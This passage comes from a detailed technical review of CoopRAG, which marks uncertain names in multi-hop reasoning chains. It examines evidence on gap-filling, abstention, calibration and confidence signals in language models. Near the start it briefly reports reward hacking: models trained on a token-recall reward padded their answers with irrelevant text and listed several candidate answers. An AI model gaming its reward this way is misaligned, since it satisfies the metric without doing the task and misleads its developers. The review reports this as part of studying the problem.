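Every model improved, but the gain shrank from 8.1 points for the smallest to 3.3 for the largest. These are all small models, so the results are weak evidence of how a leading model would respond. Some of the gain may come from general practice with a search tool rather than from filling gaps.

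Wu and colleagues found that models can exploit token recall. When they used it as the reward, the model learned to pad its answers with irrelevant text, because extra words can raise recall but never lower it. When they added a penalty for long answers, the model started listing several possible answers within the limit. They then switched to a reward based on whether another language model judged the answer correct. The scores in the table still use token recall, but the final reward did not train the models to maximize it, so they were less likely to exploit it.

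One of their experiments comes close to marking uncertain names. They hid the items that the model found hardest to predict, rather than random ones. On its own, this improved results on the FanOutQA question set but seemed to worsen them on HotpotQA and Bamboogle. When training started with one hidden item per paragraph and gradually increased to four, hiding the hardest items improved results on all three. A model may therefore need practice with easy gaps before it can learn from those that match its weaknesses.

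The training never teaches the model to leave a gap open when the search finds nothing, because every hidden item has a correct answer and the model gets its answer reward only by supplying it. CoopRAG's filling prompt doesn't include that option either.

### Why a visible gap is easier to fill

A system could also delete doubtful names and rely on the model to detect what is missing. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) found in *AbsenceBench* that models are surprisingly bad at this. They gave each model a poem, a number sequence or a set of code changes, along with a copy that had about 10% of its lines or numbers removed. They then asked it to list what was missing, a task that a simple program could do perfectly.

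They then repeated the test with a visible placeholder wherever they had removed something. One version used a label with the words "missing line", and another used ten underscores. The table gives the average F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the missing items and lists few that were not missing.

| Model | No placeholder | Underscores | "Missing line" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
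| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 54.5 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 46.5 | 52.1 |

Fu and colleagues suggest that this has to do with attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on other parts of its input as it writes. Deleted text leaves the model no position to attend to unless a placeholder marks where the text was.

The experiment doesn't prove this explanation, because a placeholder also makes the task easier by showing the model where to look. The model then only has to find the matching place in the original. The models tested were also from early 2025, and newer ones may do much better without placeholders.

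Still, the results are a good reason to keep the marks in the chain when the model fills it in, even if the system removes them from the search query. T²RAG keeps them in the chain and removes them from the query. The label also worked better than underscores for all three models, so a word such as UNCERTAIN may be better than a blank space.

Marks can't help with a step that the model left out of the chain. CoopRAG prompts the model to add any missing triples, but the model first has to detect that something is missing. If the film chain had contained no triple for Chiffre's death, for example, no UNCERTAIN would have marked the missing date.

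### Guessing first and correcting later

Instead of leaving gaps, a system can let the model write a full chain and then correct it. Verify-and-Edit, a method from 2023, does this. As Su and colleagues describe it, the model writes several chains for the same question, and the system checks whether they agree less than average. If they do, it searches for outside information and edits the reasoning to match. The sentences FLARE drafts are also guesses, like these uncorrected chains.

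Correcting a guess is harder in one respect than filling a marked gap, because the system must first detect the error, whereas a mark shows the model what to look up. If every chain gives the same false date for Mitchell's death, for example, Verify-and-Edit finds no disagreement and so does not check the date.

But a method that corrects can also catch errors that the model would never have marked. If a system compared every triple in the unmarked film chain with the article on Mitchell, it would find the false date of his death. A method that only fills gaps would leave the date alone if the model had not marked it as uncertain. A system could combine the two approaches by having the model fill the marked gaps and then check the rest of the chain against the same documents.

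Correction also depends on finding the right documents. The search with the guessed Castricum chain missed the article on North Holland, so a model correcting the chain from those results could not have found the King's Commissioner. It would need a separate search for each doubtful statement, or a query without the false names.

Su and colleagues also object that repeatedly rewriting an answer wastes computation, because the model regenerates much of the same text, and that it may introduce new false statements. Filling a gap changes only one value at a time. CoopRAG loses some of this advantage because its model rewrites the whole chain and could in principle alter a triple that was already correct.

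The evidence doesn't clearly show whether looking things up first is better than guessing and correcting. Su and colleagues quote results for two other systems from 2023 that used the same OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Self-Ask looks up the answer to one sub-question at a time, while ITER-RETGEN writes a complete answer, searches with it, and then revises it. Self-Ask scored 37% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 28% on MuSiQue, compared with 36% and 26% for ITER-RETGEN, but these differences are too small to show that its approach is better. Both systems beat step-by-step reasoning without a search, which scored 30% and 19%.

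## What marking did to final answers and false statements

Ko and colleagues tested whether marking improves final answers by running CoopRAG with and without uncertainty marks on 1,000 questions from each dataset. The table shows exact match (EM) scores.

| Dataset | Without marks | With marks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 60.9 | 65.6 | +4.7 |
| MuSiQue | 47.2 | 52.3 | +5.1 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 65.6 | 71.7 | +6.1 |

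The version with marks got 47 to 61 more questions right per thousand. The paper gives no margin of error for these scores, but the differences are probably not due to chance. By a rough calculation, two equally good versions would show a difference as large as any of these in fewer than 1 in 30 such comparisons. The scores with marks match those of CoopRAG with GPT-4o-mini, so the test seems to have used that model.

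These gains make up much of CoopRAG's lead over other systems. HopRAG, one of its closest competitors, scored 62.0 on HotpotQA, 42.2 on MuSiQue and 61.1 on 2WikiMultihopQA with the same language model. Without marks, CoopRAG falls slightly behind HopRAG on HotpotQA and keeps about half its lead on the other two.

The number of false answers probably fell in this test, because the EM score rose and CoopRAG's answer prompt doesn't give the model the option of declining. When a model can decline, a higher EM score doesn't necessarily mean fewer false answers. If the model answered every question, the share of answers that didn't match the reference fell from 39.1% to 34.4% on HotpotQA, from 52.8% to 47.7% on MuSiQue and from 34.4% to 28.3% on 2WikiMultihopQA. Some of those answers were presumably right but worded differently, so the true error rates are lower.

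### Two changes tested as one

The version without marks also skips the filling step, an extra call that resolves the marked uncertainties, so its guesses are never checked. Either the marking or the extra call could have produced the gain.

Much of the gain in right answers on HotpotQA probably arose after the search. Marking raised Recall@2 by only 1.2 points. Since most HotpotQA questions need two documents, that is about 24 more needed documents in the top two results across 1,000 questions, compared with 47 more right answers. This comparison is limited because the model reads more than two documents and the paper doesn't report Recall@5 for the unmarked version.

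The version of CoopRAG that fills the chain and answers in a single call makes it possible to estimate roughly where the gain comes from. The table shows the relevant HotpotQA scores with GPT-4o-mini.

| Version | EM |
|---|---|
| Guessed chain, never revised | 60.9 |
| Marked chain, filled and answered in one call | 63.1 |
| Marked chain, filled in a separate call | 65.6 (64.7 elsewhere in the paper) |
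| Guessed chain, revised in a separate call | Not tested |

Marking and filling without an extra call added 2.2 points. The separate call added another 2.5 points, or 1.6 using the lower score. So about half of the gain may come from the extra call rather than the marks.

This split is only rough. The scores come from different experiments, and 2.2 points is just 22 questions, which could be due to chance. Those 2.2 points also combine the effect of the marks with that of the instruction to fill them. Marks helped the search least on HotpotQA, so they may account for more of the gain on the other two datasets.

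The untested version in the last row would be the most informative one to test. If a model guessed freely and then corrected its chain from the documents, it might recover much of what it lost by guessing. *Can Hallucinations Be Useful?* (2026) describes such a system for small language models. The model answers at once, turns its answer into triples, searches with them and then looks for its own mistakes. In one example, it first names the video game *Unity*, which is set in Paris, then studies the background to that answer and finds the game's successor, *Syndicate*, which is set in London. The paper reports that this approach does well against more elaborate methods, but it doesn't compare guessing with marking. If a guessed chain with a correction step scored close to 65.6 in CoopRAG, the correction step would deserve most of the credit.

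### What the entropy figures measure

Ko and colleagues also use entropy to argue that marking may prevent hallucinations. The formula for entropy, which is higher when the model's probability is more spread out, is:

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

Here *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability of token *i*, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. With base-2 logarithms, the entropy is 3 bits if a model assigns equal probability to eight names. If it instead assigns 95% to a closing quotation mark and 5% to a single alternative, the entropy is 0.29 bits.

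The paper reports two comparisons, each as a ratio of average entropies.

| Comparison | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| When writing UNCERTAIN, relative to just afterwards | 8.59 | 8.88 | 9.92 |
| When writing FILL without marks, relative to with marks | 5.13 | 6.32 | 5.62 |

The drop in the first row may come mostly from the punctuation after each mark, and drops of this size are common in text that models write. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) measured entropy across about a million tokens of step-by-step reasoning. About half of the tokens had entropy below 0.01, and a fifth had entropy above 0.672, which is at least 67 times as high. The low-entropy tokens were often word endings or fragments of code and formulas, which are easy to predict from the surrounding text.

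The second row has the advantage of comparing the two versions at the same point, the end of the chain. But if the unmarked version usually ended with a guessed answer instead of FILL, as in both printed runs, the row compares a name the model had to choose with a symbol the prompt dictates. The symbol would have lower entropy even if marking didn't prevent any false statements.

If the unmarked version usually did write FILL, another explanation is that a model that has already written UNCERTAIN several times may find another symbol of that kind easier to predict. In both cases, the model writes the end of this chain before the search, so its entropy there doesn't show whether the final answer is true.

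Low entropy sometimes goes with accuracy. *ERR+* (2026) found that entropy fell more sharply during correct mathematical reasoning than during incorrect reasoning. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) found that correct answers had lower entropy than wrong ones, but also that entropy was lower when the prompt called for step-by-step reasoning, so the form of a prompt can affect entropy too. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) notes that some low-entropy tokens are overconfident hallucinations.

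Both papers that linked entropy to accuracy separated correct from incorrect outputs before comparing them. Ko and colleagues didn't, so their figures can't show that the model made fewer false statements when entropy was lower.

### Right, wrong and missing answers on FreshQA

The best evidence on false answers comes from FreshQA, a set of questions that includes some about facts likely to change over time. Ko and colleagues used a language model to grade the answers to 553 of these questions. An answer was correct if it contained the reference answer without contradicting it, incorrect if it contradicted the reference answer, and "not attempted" if it lacked necessary information but didn't contradict the reference answer. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

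| System | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Incorrect share of attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoopRAG | 283 | 250 | 20 | 47% |
| HopRAG | 233 | 275 | 45 | 54% |
| HippoRAG2 | 225 | 297 | 31 | 57% |

CoopRAG gave the most correct answers and the fewest incorrect ones, so it did best whatever the penalty for a wrong answer, provided that a missing answer scores zero. Still, nearly half of its attempted answers were wrong.

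CoopRAG gave 50 more correct answers than HopRAG but only 25 fewer incorrect ones, because it also left 25 fewer questions unattempted. With 553 questions, a difference of 25 wrong answers is small enough to be chance. CoopRAG's lead over HippoRAG2 is more convincing, with 47 fewer wrong answers.

CoopRAG left the fewest questions unattempted. Better searching doesn't fully explain this, because even among the questions that each system failed to answer correctly, CoopRAG left only 7% unattempted, compared with 9% for HippoRAG2 and 14% for HopRAG. So when CoopRAG didn't have the right answer, it was more likely than the others to give a wrong one. The "not attempted" label also covers incomplete answers, so these figures may overstate how often the systems declined to answer.

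In the paper's table, leaving fewer questions unattempted counts as better. That makes sense if users need an answer every time. But if the aim is to reduce hallucination, replacing a wrong answer with "I don't know" is an improvement.

These results are for whole systems, which differ in their retrievers, rerankers and prompts as well as in marking. Ko and colleagues didn't run the version without marks on FreshQA, so the marks' contribution to the difference is unknown. They also tested CoopRAG on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where it scored 58.3 on exact match and HopRAG scored 50.2. They graded FreshQA answers with a method designed for SimpleQA, but for SimpleQA they report only exact match and F1, which don't separate wrong answers from missing ones.

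Exact match would have been a poor measure on FreshQA too, because many of the reference answers are whole sentences. CoopRAG scored only 26.6 on exact match, although the grader accepted 51% of its answers.

### Why marked doubt doesn't reach the answer

Marking doubts doesn't necessarily make CoopRAG decline to answer more often. Its filling prompt requires a value for every gap, and the completed chain doesn't show which values the model originally doubted. The answer prompt then requires the most concise term from the chain or the documents. It tells the model to verify the answer against the documents, but not what to do if they don't support it.

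Models also tend to leave their uncertainty out of their final answers without such prompts. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that they should not answer definitively, for example because information was missing or a premise was false. Reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports the same mismatch.

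In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko and colleagues found that models with more correct answers on FreshQA tended to be worse at declining questions whose answers had changed since their training. CoopRAG also combined higher accuracy with fewer missing answers, though the models in *AbstentionBench* worked without search.

Adding a prompt that described when not to answer made both ordinary and reasoning models decline more often. Changing CoopRAG's prompts could therefore probably make it decline some of the questions it now answers incorrectly.

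The completed chain may itself discourage the model from declining to answer. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) added a confident earlier statement by the assistant to the model's input. When the evidence was neutral, this lowered the rate of declining by 31.9 points for Google's Gemma and 6.7 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss. A third model, Nemotron, almost never declined under any wording. CoopRAG's completed chain also consists of confident statements the model wrote earlier, but CoopRAG presents it as part of the task rather than as a previous turn in a conversation.

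More elaborate searching can have a similar effect. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, wrote 300 questions about features of the video game *Minecraft* that the available documents were too old to cover. They then measured how often 27 models, some with two settings, admitted that they lacked the answer:

- Without a search, the models admitted this 17.1% of the time on average.
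- With one search, the figure rose to 56.4%.
- When the models could request up to two more rounds of searching, it fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed (68.5% to 69.3%).

Combining query rewriting with reranking also lowered the rate for all 12 models on which Thakur and colleagues tried it. CoopRAG expands its query and reranks its results too, but in different ways.

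One example suggests why this happens. GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube after a single search, but after searching further, it answered using a passage about Magma Cubes. A better search can bring in documents that are closely related to the question but don't answer it, and these can make an unsupported answer look supported.

### False statements behind a right answer

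Nobody has reported how many false statements CoopRAG's completed chains contain. Exact match doesn't measure this, because a chain with a false value can still lead to the right answer. In the film question, for example, the article on Bruce M. Mitchell describes him as active from 1914 to 1934. Suppose the model had copied 1934 as his year of death instead of 1952. The system would still have named the right film, because Yvan Chiffre died after both years, but a user who read the chain as an explanation would have learned a false date.

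A model can also reach the right answer without using the chain. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) removed the reasoning from solutions to problems from a mathematics competition. DeepSeek-V3.1 still got 46.33% of the answers right when it could keep writing, evidently by redoing the reasoning itself, but none when it had to state the answer at once. CoopRAG's answer prompt calls for only a short phrase, which leaves GPT-4o-mini little room to do this. But a model such as o3, which reasons before it answers, could work from the documents and ignore a faulty chain. Its accuracy would then be a poor measure of whether the chain was true.

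Wrong fills are most likely when the search returns a related page that lacks the needed fact. *CLADE* (2026) tested pages that name only a broad category, such as a page that mentions that a town is in a Dutch province when the question asks which one. Compared with deleting the sentence that names the category, keeping it made models decline to answer 17.4 percentage points less often and give wrong answers 5.1 points more often. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, declined 43.8% of the time with the category and 70.0% without it.

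Token probabilities weren't much help in identifying wrong answers. In models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, wrong guesses had an average probability of 0.77 to 0.99. A CoopRAG model that fills a gap from the wrong document might therefore be just as confident as one that fills it correctly.

Researchers also told the models not to answer when the page named only a broad category. The models declined 15.2 points more often on those pages, but they also declined 9.1 points more often on pages that did contain the answer, which reduced correct answers by 6.3 points. Adding an "unknown" option to CoopRAG's filling prompt might involve a similar trade-off.

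With 2WikiMultihopQA's reference triples, it would be fairly simple to measure how often CoopRAG fills in a false value. A researcher could count these errors separately for cases where the search had found the needed document and cases where it hadn't. Checking the unmarked names in the same chains would show whether the filling step corrects any of them. Gu and colleagues' *Omanic* questions, which also have a reference answer for each step, would allow a similar test.

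### Newer models

No replication or detailed critique of CoopRAG seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the evidence on its marks still comes from its designers. The strongest model they tested was o3, from 2025, and they tested it only with marks. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with o3 raised exact match on HotpotQA by 6.4 points, more than marking and filling did for GPT-4o-mini.

Marks could be more or less useful for current models. A model that recalls more names correctly has fewer false ones to remove, and a model that reasons at length can correct its chain before answering. But a better model may also choose better what to mark, and so blank out fewer names that it knows.

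Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between a model's release date and how often it admitted that it lacked an answer, even though larger models answered more questions correctly. We therefore can't assume that newer models handle missing information better. Ko and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could run CoopRAG with and without marks on a current model.

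## How well a model's stated doubt matches its errors

A model that can mark its doubts can make two kinds of mistakes. It can leave a wrong name unmarked, which puts a false name into the search query, or it can mark a name it knows, which removes a useful one. Precision and recall measure these mistakes separately. Precision is the share of marked names that would have been wrong. Recall is the share of wrong names that the model marked, and is different from Recall@*k*, which counts documents.

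### The two mistakes in numbers

Suppose a model would get 30 of 100 names wrong if it had to write them all. When it can mark uncertain names instead, it marks 25, and 18 of those would have been wrong.

| | Would be wrong | Would be right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 18 | 7 | 25 |
| Written | 12 | 63 | 75 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Of the 25 names the model marks as uncertain, 18 are wrong, a precision of 72%. Those 18 are 60% of the 30 wrong names (the recall), and the 12 it doesn't mark still get into the query.

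The benefit is larger over a whole chain. If errors are independent, a chain of four names without marks has no wrong guesses 24% of the time (0.70<sup>4</sup>). With marks, each slot has a 12% chance of holding a wrong name, so this rises to 60% (0.88<sup>4</sup>). Marking 25 names at random would raise it only to 36%. Real errors probably cluster, because a question about an obscure person tends to have several hard slots, so more chains would be free of wrong guesses than these figures suggest, with or without marks.

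The marks also reduce the share of chains that contain all four correct names, from 24% to 16%. In the earlier rule of thumb, a correct name improves the search by *g* and a wrong one harms it by *c*. The marks avoid 18*c* of harm and lose 7*g* of benefit, so they improve the search overall if *c* is at least 39% of *g*.

In the film question, the model marked both wrong values and three correct ones, so by the earlier count CoopRAG's marks had a recall of 100% and a precision of 40%. The 38% that Guo and colleagues measured is closer to recall, though it counts whole answers rather than names.

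### Calibration and ranking

Most studies ask the model for a percentage instead of a mark. The percentages are calibrated if they agree with how often the model is right, so that about 70% of the names it gives a confidence of 70% are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ<sub>*b*</sub> (*n*<sub>*b*</sub> / *N*) × | acc(*b*) − conf(*b*) |

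Here *n*<sub>*b*</sub> is the number of answers in group *b*, *N* is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the group's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose the model gives 60 of the 100 names a confidence of 90% and gets 48 of them right (80%). It gives the other 40 a confidence of 60% and gets 22 right (55%). The gaps are 10 and 5 percentage points, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

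A model can have a low ECE and still be bad at marking uncertain steps. If it gave all 100 names a confidence of 70% and 70 were right, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence scores wouldn't help anyone find the 30 wrong ones. To separate them, the model must give wrong names lower confidence than right ones. AUROC, or AUC, measures how often it does this for a random pair of one wrong and one right name. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

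The marks in the example have an AUROC of 0.75. The model marks 60% of the wrong names and leaves 90% of the right ones unmarked, so in a random pair of one wrong and one right name, it marks only the wrong one 54% of the time. In another 42% of pairs, it marks both names or neither, and those pairs count half.

Ranking matters more than calibration if a developer sets the threshold. A model that is always 20 points too confident can still mark the right names if the threshold is 20 points higher. But CoopRAG's prompt contains no threshold, so the threshold is left to the model, and an overconfident model will probably mark too little.

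Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that the main obstacle to removing false statements is that models' confidence scores do not rank correct answers above wrong ones reliably enough. The published results they reviewed mostly showed an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85 for factual questions. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut errors to 5% of the answers it gave, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%, and the loss became negligible only at 0.95 or above.

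Marking steps for a search is more forgiving than that, because the documents may supply a name the model left blank. Marks can also be useful before a system gets down to 5%, as the worked example shows.

### Stated confidence compared with other signals

Early studies had encouraging but mixed results, which ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) review in *ConfidenceBench*. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that models could express calibrated confidence with suitable prompts. Tian and colleagues (2023) got meaningful estimates in *Just Ask for Calibration* by asking models for a probability. Xiong and colleagues (2023) found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that stated confidence was often too high, though calibration tended to improve in more capable models.

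That last finding also holds for more recent models, with exceptions. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with agreement, the share of ten sampled answers that match. The table shows results on 8,000 hard multiple-choice questions from SuperGPQA.

| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, agreement | ECE, stated | ECE, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
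| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

Claude was much better calibrated than the other models but only slightly better at ranking its answers. Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement on six sets of questions. Across these sets, the ECE for stated confidence was 0.03 to 0.08 for Claude and 0.12 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Stated confidence ranked answers better than agreement did on all six sets for Claude, but worse on all of them for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So the model matters as much as the method, and a prompt that gets useful uncertainty marks from one model may not work with another.

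However, most of these questions test reasoning, while marking a name as uncertain mainly requires the model to judge its own memory. On short factual lookups, agreement outperformed even the method Zhang and colleagues propose.

One method gives the model a record of its past results. For each new question, it finds 50 similar ones on which the model stated a similar confidence and calculates the share the model got right. The model also reads these cases and restates its confidence, and the method averages that figure with the share. On SuperGPQA, this raised AUROC to between 0.70 and 0.77 and cut ECE to between 0.03 and 0.09. The grades must come from outside the model. When the model graded its own past answers, the result was worse than with no grades, because it missed the errors it was confident about. To help mark uncertain steps, a developer could build such a record by checking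 the names a model writes against the documents that a search later returns.

In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score:

Brier = average of (*p* − *y*)<sup>2</sup>

Here *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a model that guesses among four options and states 25% each time should score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer, who scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guessing baseline. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367 though it is one of the newer models.

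These scores partly measure knowledge, because a model that is right more often can score lower with the same calibration. The models could also recognise an answer among the options, whereas a model writing a reasoning chain has to produce the name itself. All the models in both comparisons are older than the best models of December 2026.

Token probability was slightly better than stated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones when one open model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, answered trivia questions. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, 2026). The gap may be wider in smaller models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes stated confidence in the 4-billion-parameter version as uninformative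 and reports that entropy from a single pass was substantially better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Doubt about a single name

These figures are for whole answers, but a marker has to pick out the one doubtful name in a longer text. Obeso and colleagues tested whether Llama models could identify their own hallucinations. After a model had written an answer, they quoted one of its sentences back and asked it, yes or no, whether the sentence contained a hallucination. AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.89 on short trivia answers, but only between 0.58 and 0.68 on long answers full of names and dates, where the 70-billion-parameter model did better than the 8-billion one.

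Two details make this more worrying for marking uncertain steps. The researchers left out sentences that mixed true and false entities, which are the hardest to judge and perhaps the most like a reasoning chain with one wrong date. They also found that asking about a whole sentence worked significantly better than asking about an individual name, which is what CoopRAG's mark assesses. However, a triple is short, so it may be more like the trivia answers than the essays.

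The trivia figures are probably too favorable as well, because Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or in none. This excludes the names a model gets right only some of the time, which seem the most natural ones to mark as uncertain.

Token probabilities can also be weak indicators of error for individual entities. *HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) scored entities in biographies written by GPT-3.5. Across ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, likelihood and entropy had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.59, little better than chance. The best of the five scores tested, Focus, reached about 0.78. Model size made almost no difference. But the probabilities came from the open models, so they measure how likely each entity was under those models, not GPT-3.5's own confidence in what it wrote.

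Obeso and colleagues also ran a test that shows what single-name detection is worth in practice. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer questions from SimpleQA, and stopped it whenever their probe on its activations gave any token a score above 0.5. The share of questions it attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%, and accuracy on those rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. Out of 100 questions, that works out roughly as follows:

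| | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Without the probe | 55 | 21 |
| Stopped by the probe | 45 | 12 |
| Still given | 9 | 10 |

The probe's recall was about 83% and its precision about 80%, both better than in the worked example, but it also stopped more than half of the model's right answers. The precision was only about 8 points better than chance, because 72% of the attempted answers were wrong and stopping answers at random would have had a precision of 72%. The precision of marks should be reported with the underlying error rate, since a precision of 72% is good if 30% of the names are wrong but no better than chance if 72% are.

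Evidence on individual reasoning steps is more limited. Theron's step-by-step confidence ratings come from mathematics, and none of these studies measured uncertainty marks on names in a multi-hop chain.

### Errors made with certainty

Some wrong names would escape any mark that depends on doubt. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for cases where a model knows an answer, gives a different one, and is certain of it. Their procedure had three steps:

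1. They kept questions that the model answered correctly in all of six attempts.
2. They asked again with a harmless-looking introduction, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and kept the questions that the model now got wrong.
3. They measured certainty in the wrong answers, using the first token's probability, its lead over the runner-up, or semantic entropy.

Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. With the child's introduction, about 20% of the wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral 7B, and at least 0.9 in the version trained to follow instructions. Certainty was no lower in Gemma 2 27B than in Gemma 2 9B.

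Simhi and colleagues repeated the test with a different introduction, a story about two students taking an exam in which guessing is better than leaving a blank. The high-certainty errors were not random, since they overlapped between the two settings much more than randomly selected errors did. For the instruction-trained Mistral on trivia questions, the overlap was 36%, compared with 8% by chance.

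The researchers chose introductions that would produce errors and tested models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence of how common such errors are in ordinary use. They measured certainty from probabilities and samples rather than from the models' own statements of certainty. The study leaves out confident errors that occur because a model learned something false.

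If an irrelevant introduction can make a model fail a question it would otherwise answer correctly, a long marking prompt about hops, triples and placeholders might do so too. The model could then write a wrong name, with no sign of doubt, when it would have given the right one if asked directly.

### What reasoning does to confidence

Models that reason at length before answering are usually more accurate. In *ConfidenceBench*, more reasoning also seemed to make stated confidence more accurate, up to a point. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. The small difference between the last two scores could be due to chance.

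Token probabilities behave differently. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. They scored each signal by its prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 if the signal ranks every right answer above every wrong one and 0 if it does no better than chance. The table shows results for versions of Qwen3-VL 8B on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems. The self-judgement score is the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether its answer is correct.

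| Signal | No written reasoning | Step-by-step prompt | Version trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Self-judgement | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Single-answer accuracy rose across the columns from 64% to 70% and then 80%. Token probability became useless, while agreement improved a great deal. Self-judgement rose with prompting but fell in the version trained to reason, so its behavior in another model is hard to predict.

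Welch and colleagues attribute the collapse to what the model has already written. In one of their examples, a model has to read a length in inches from an image. Its reasoning settles on 3, the wrong answer, well before the final line. When the model reaches that line, 3 is the obvious next word, so its high probability shows only that the answer matches the reasoning.

They checked this on 3,900 cases from OK-VQA, a set of image questions that need outside knowledge, in which the reasoning mentioned the final answer. They masked every mention and measured the answer's probability again. The ratio for token probability had been 0.50 without reasoning and 0.14 with it. Masking the answer raised it to 0.48, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. The answer stayed the same throughout, so the change can't be due to better accuracy. On MathVista, masking random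 tokens made the ranking much worse, perhaps because a calculation no longer works when parts of it are missing.

The study covers models of 4 to 32 billion parameters that work with images, but the mechanism requires only that the answer appear earlier in the text, as it often does with CoopRAG's chains. In the Castricum run, the model named North Holland in a sub-question before it reached the triple that places the town in a province. It would probably have given the name a high probability in the triple even if the province had been wrong. A system that reads token probabilities from a chain should therefore use the probability at each name's first mention, or have the model write the chain before the sub-questions. Comparing the names in several chains would also work, but only if the model writes new sub-questions each time.

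### Whether a mark reflects anything inside the model

A model could write UNCERTAIN because something in its activations represents doubt, or because the prompt mentions the word and a few marks look appropriate. ffrench-Constant and colleagues warn that stated probabilities may partly reflect the prompt's framing. Some of their questions were about details that only someone present could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Models tended to state 25% on these, though they guessed right far more often. They may have based that figure on there being four options, without using any information about which answer was likelier.

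Under the standard that Yona and colleagues propose, a statement of doubt is faithful if the model would probably give a conflicting answer when asked again, whether or not its first answer was true. A researcher could easily test CoopRAG's marks this way by having the model fill each slot ten times and comparing the variety of names in marked and unmarked slots. If marked slots varied no more than the others, the marks would not be faithful. Even perfectly faithful marks would miss errors that the model repeats every time.

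Experiments by Kumaran and colleagues are good evidence that stated confidence can have an internal source. They recorded Gemma's activations at the line break just after an answer and copied them from one question to another. Copying activations from a low-confidence answer to a high-confidence one lowered the model's stated confidence, although the text of the question and answer was unchanged. Copying between two high-confidence answers did not have this effect. Token probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Stated confidence therefore seems to reflect an assessment of the answer that goes beyond token probabilities.

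A model's stated confidence doesn't always reflect that internal assessment. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that Miao and Ungar (2026) found that models represent how likely they are to be right and how confident they will claim to be along unrelated directions in their activations. A model could therefore have a usable internal signal of error and still state a confidence level that doesn't reflect it, which would be consistent with probes' advantage over asking the model.

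The timing of the model's confidence assessment is a problem for uncertainty marks. In Gemma, the assessment appeared after the answer. When Kumaran and colleagues altered the activations at the last position before the answer, stated confidence did not change. But the model writes UNCERTAIN in place of a name, so it has to choose the mark before there is a name to assess. It may have to rely on cruder signals, such as the one Anthropic found for familiar names. This is only an inference from where Kumaran and colleagues found the signal, since they didn't study such marks.

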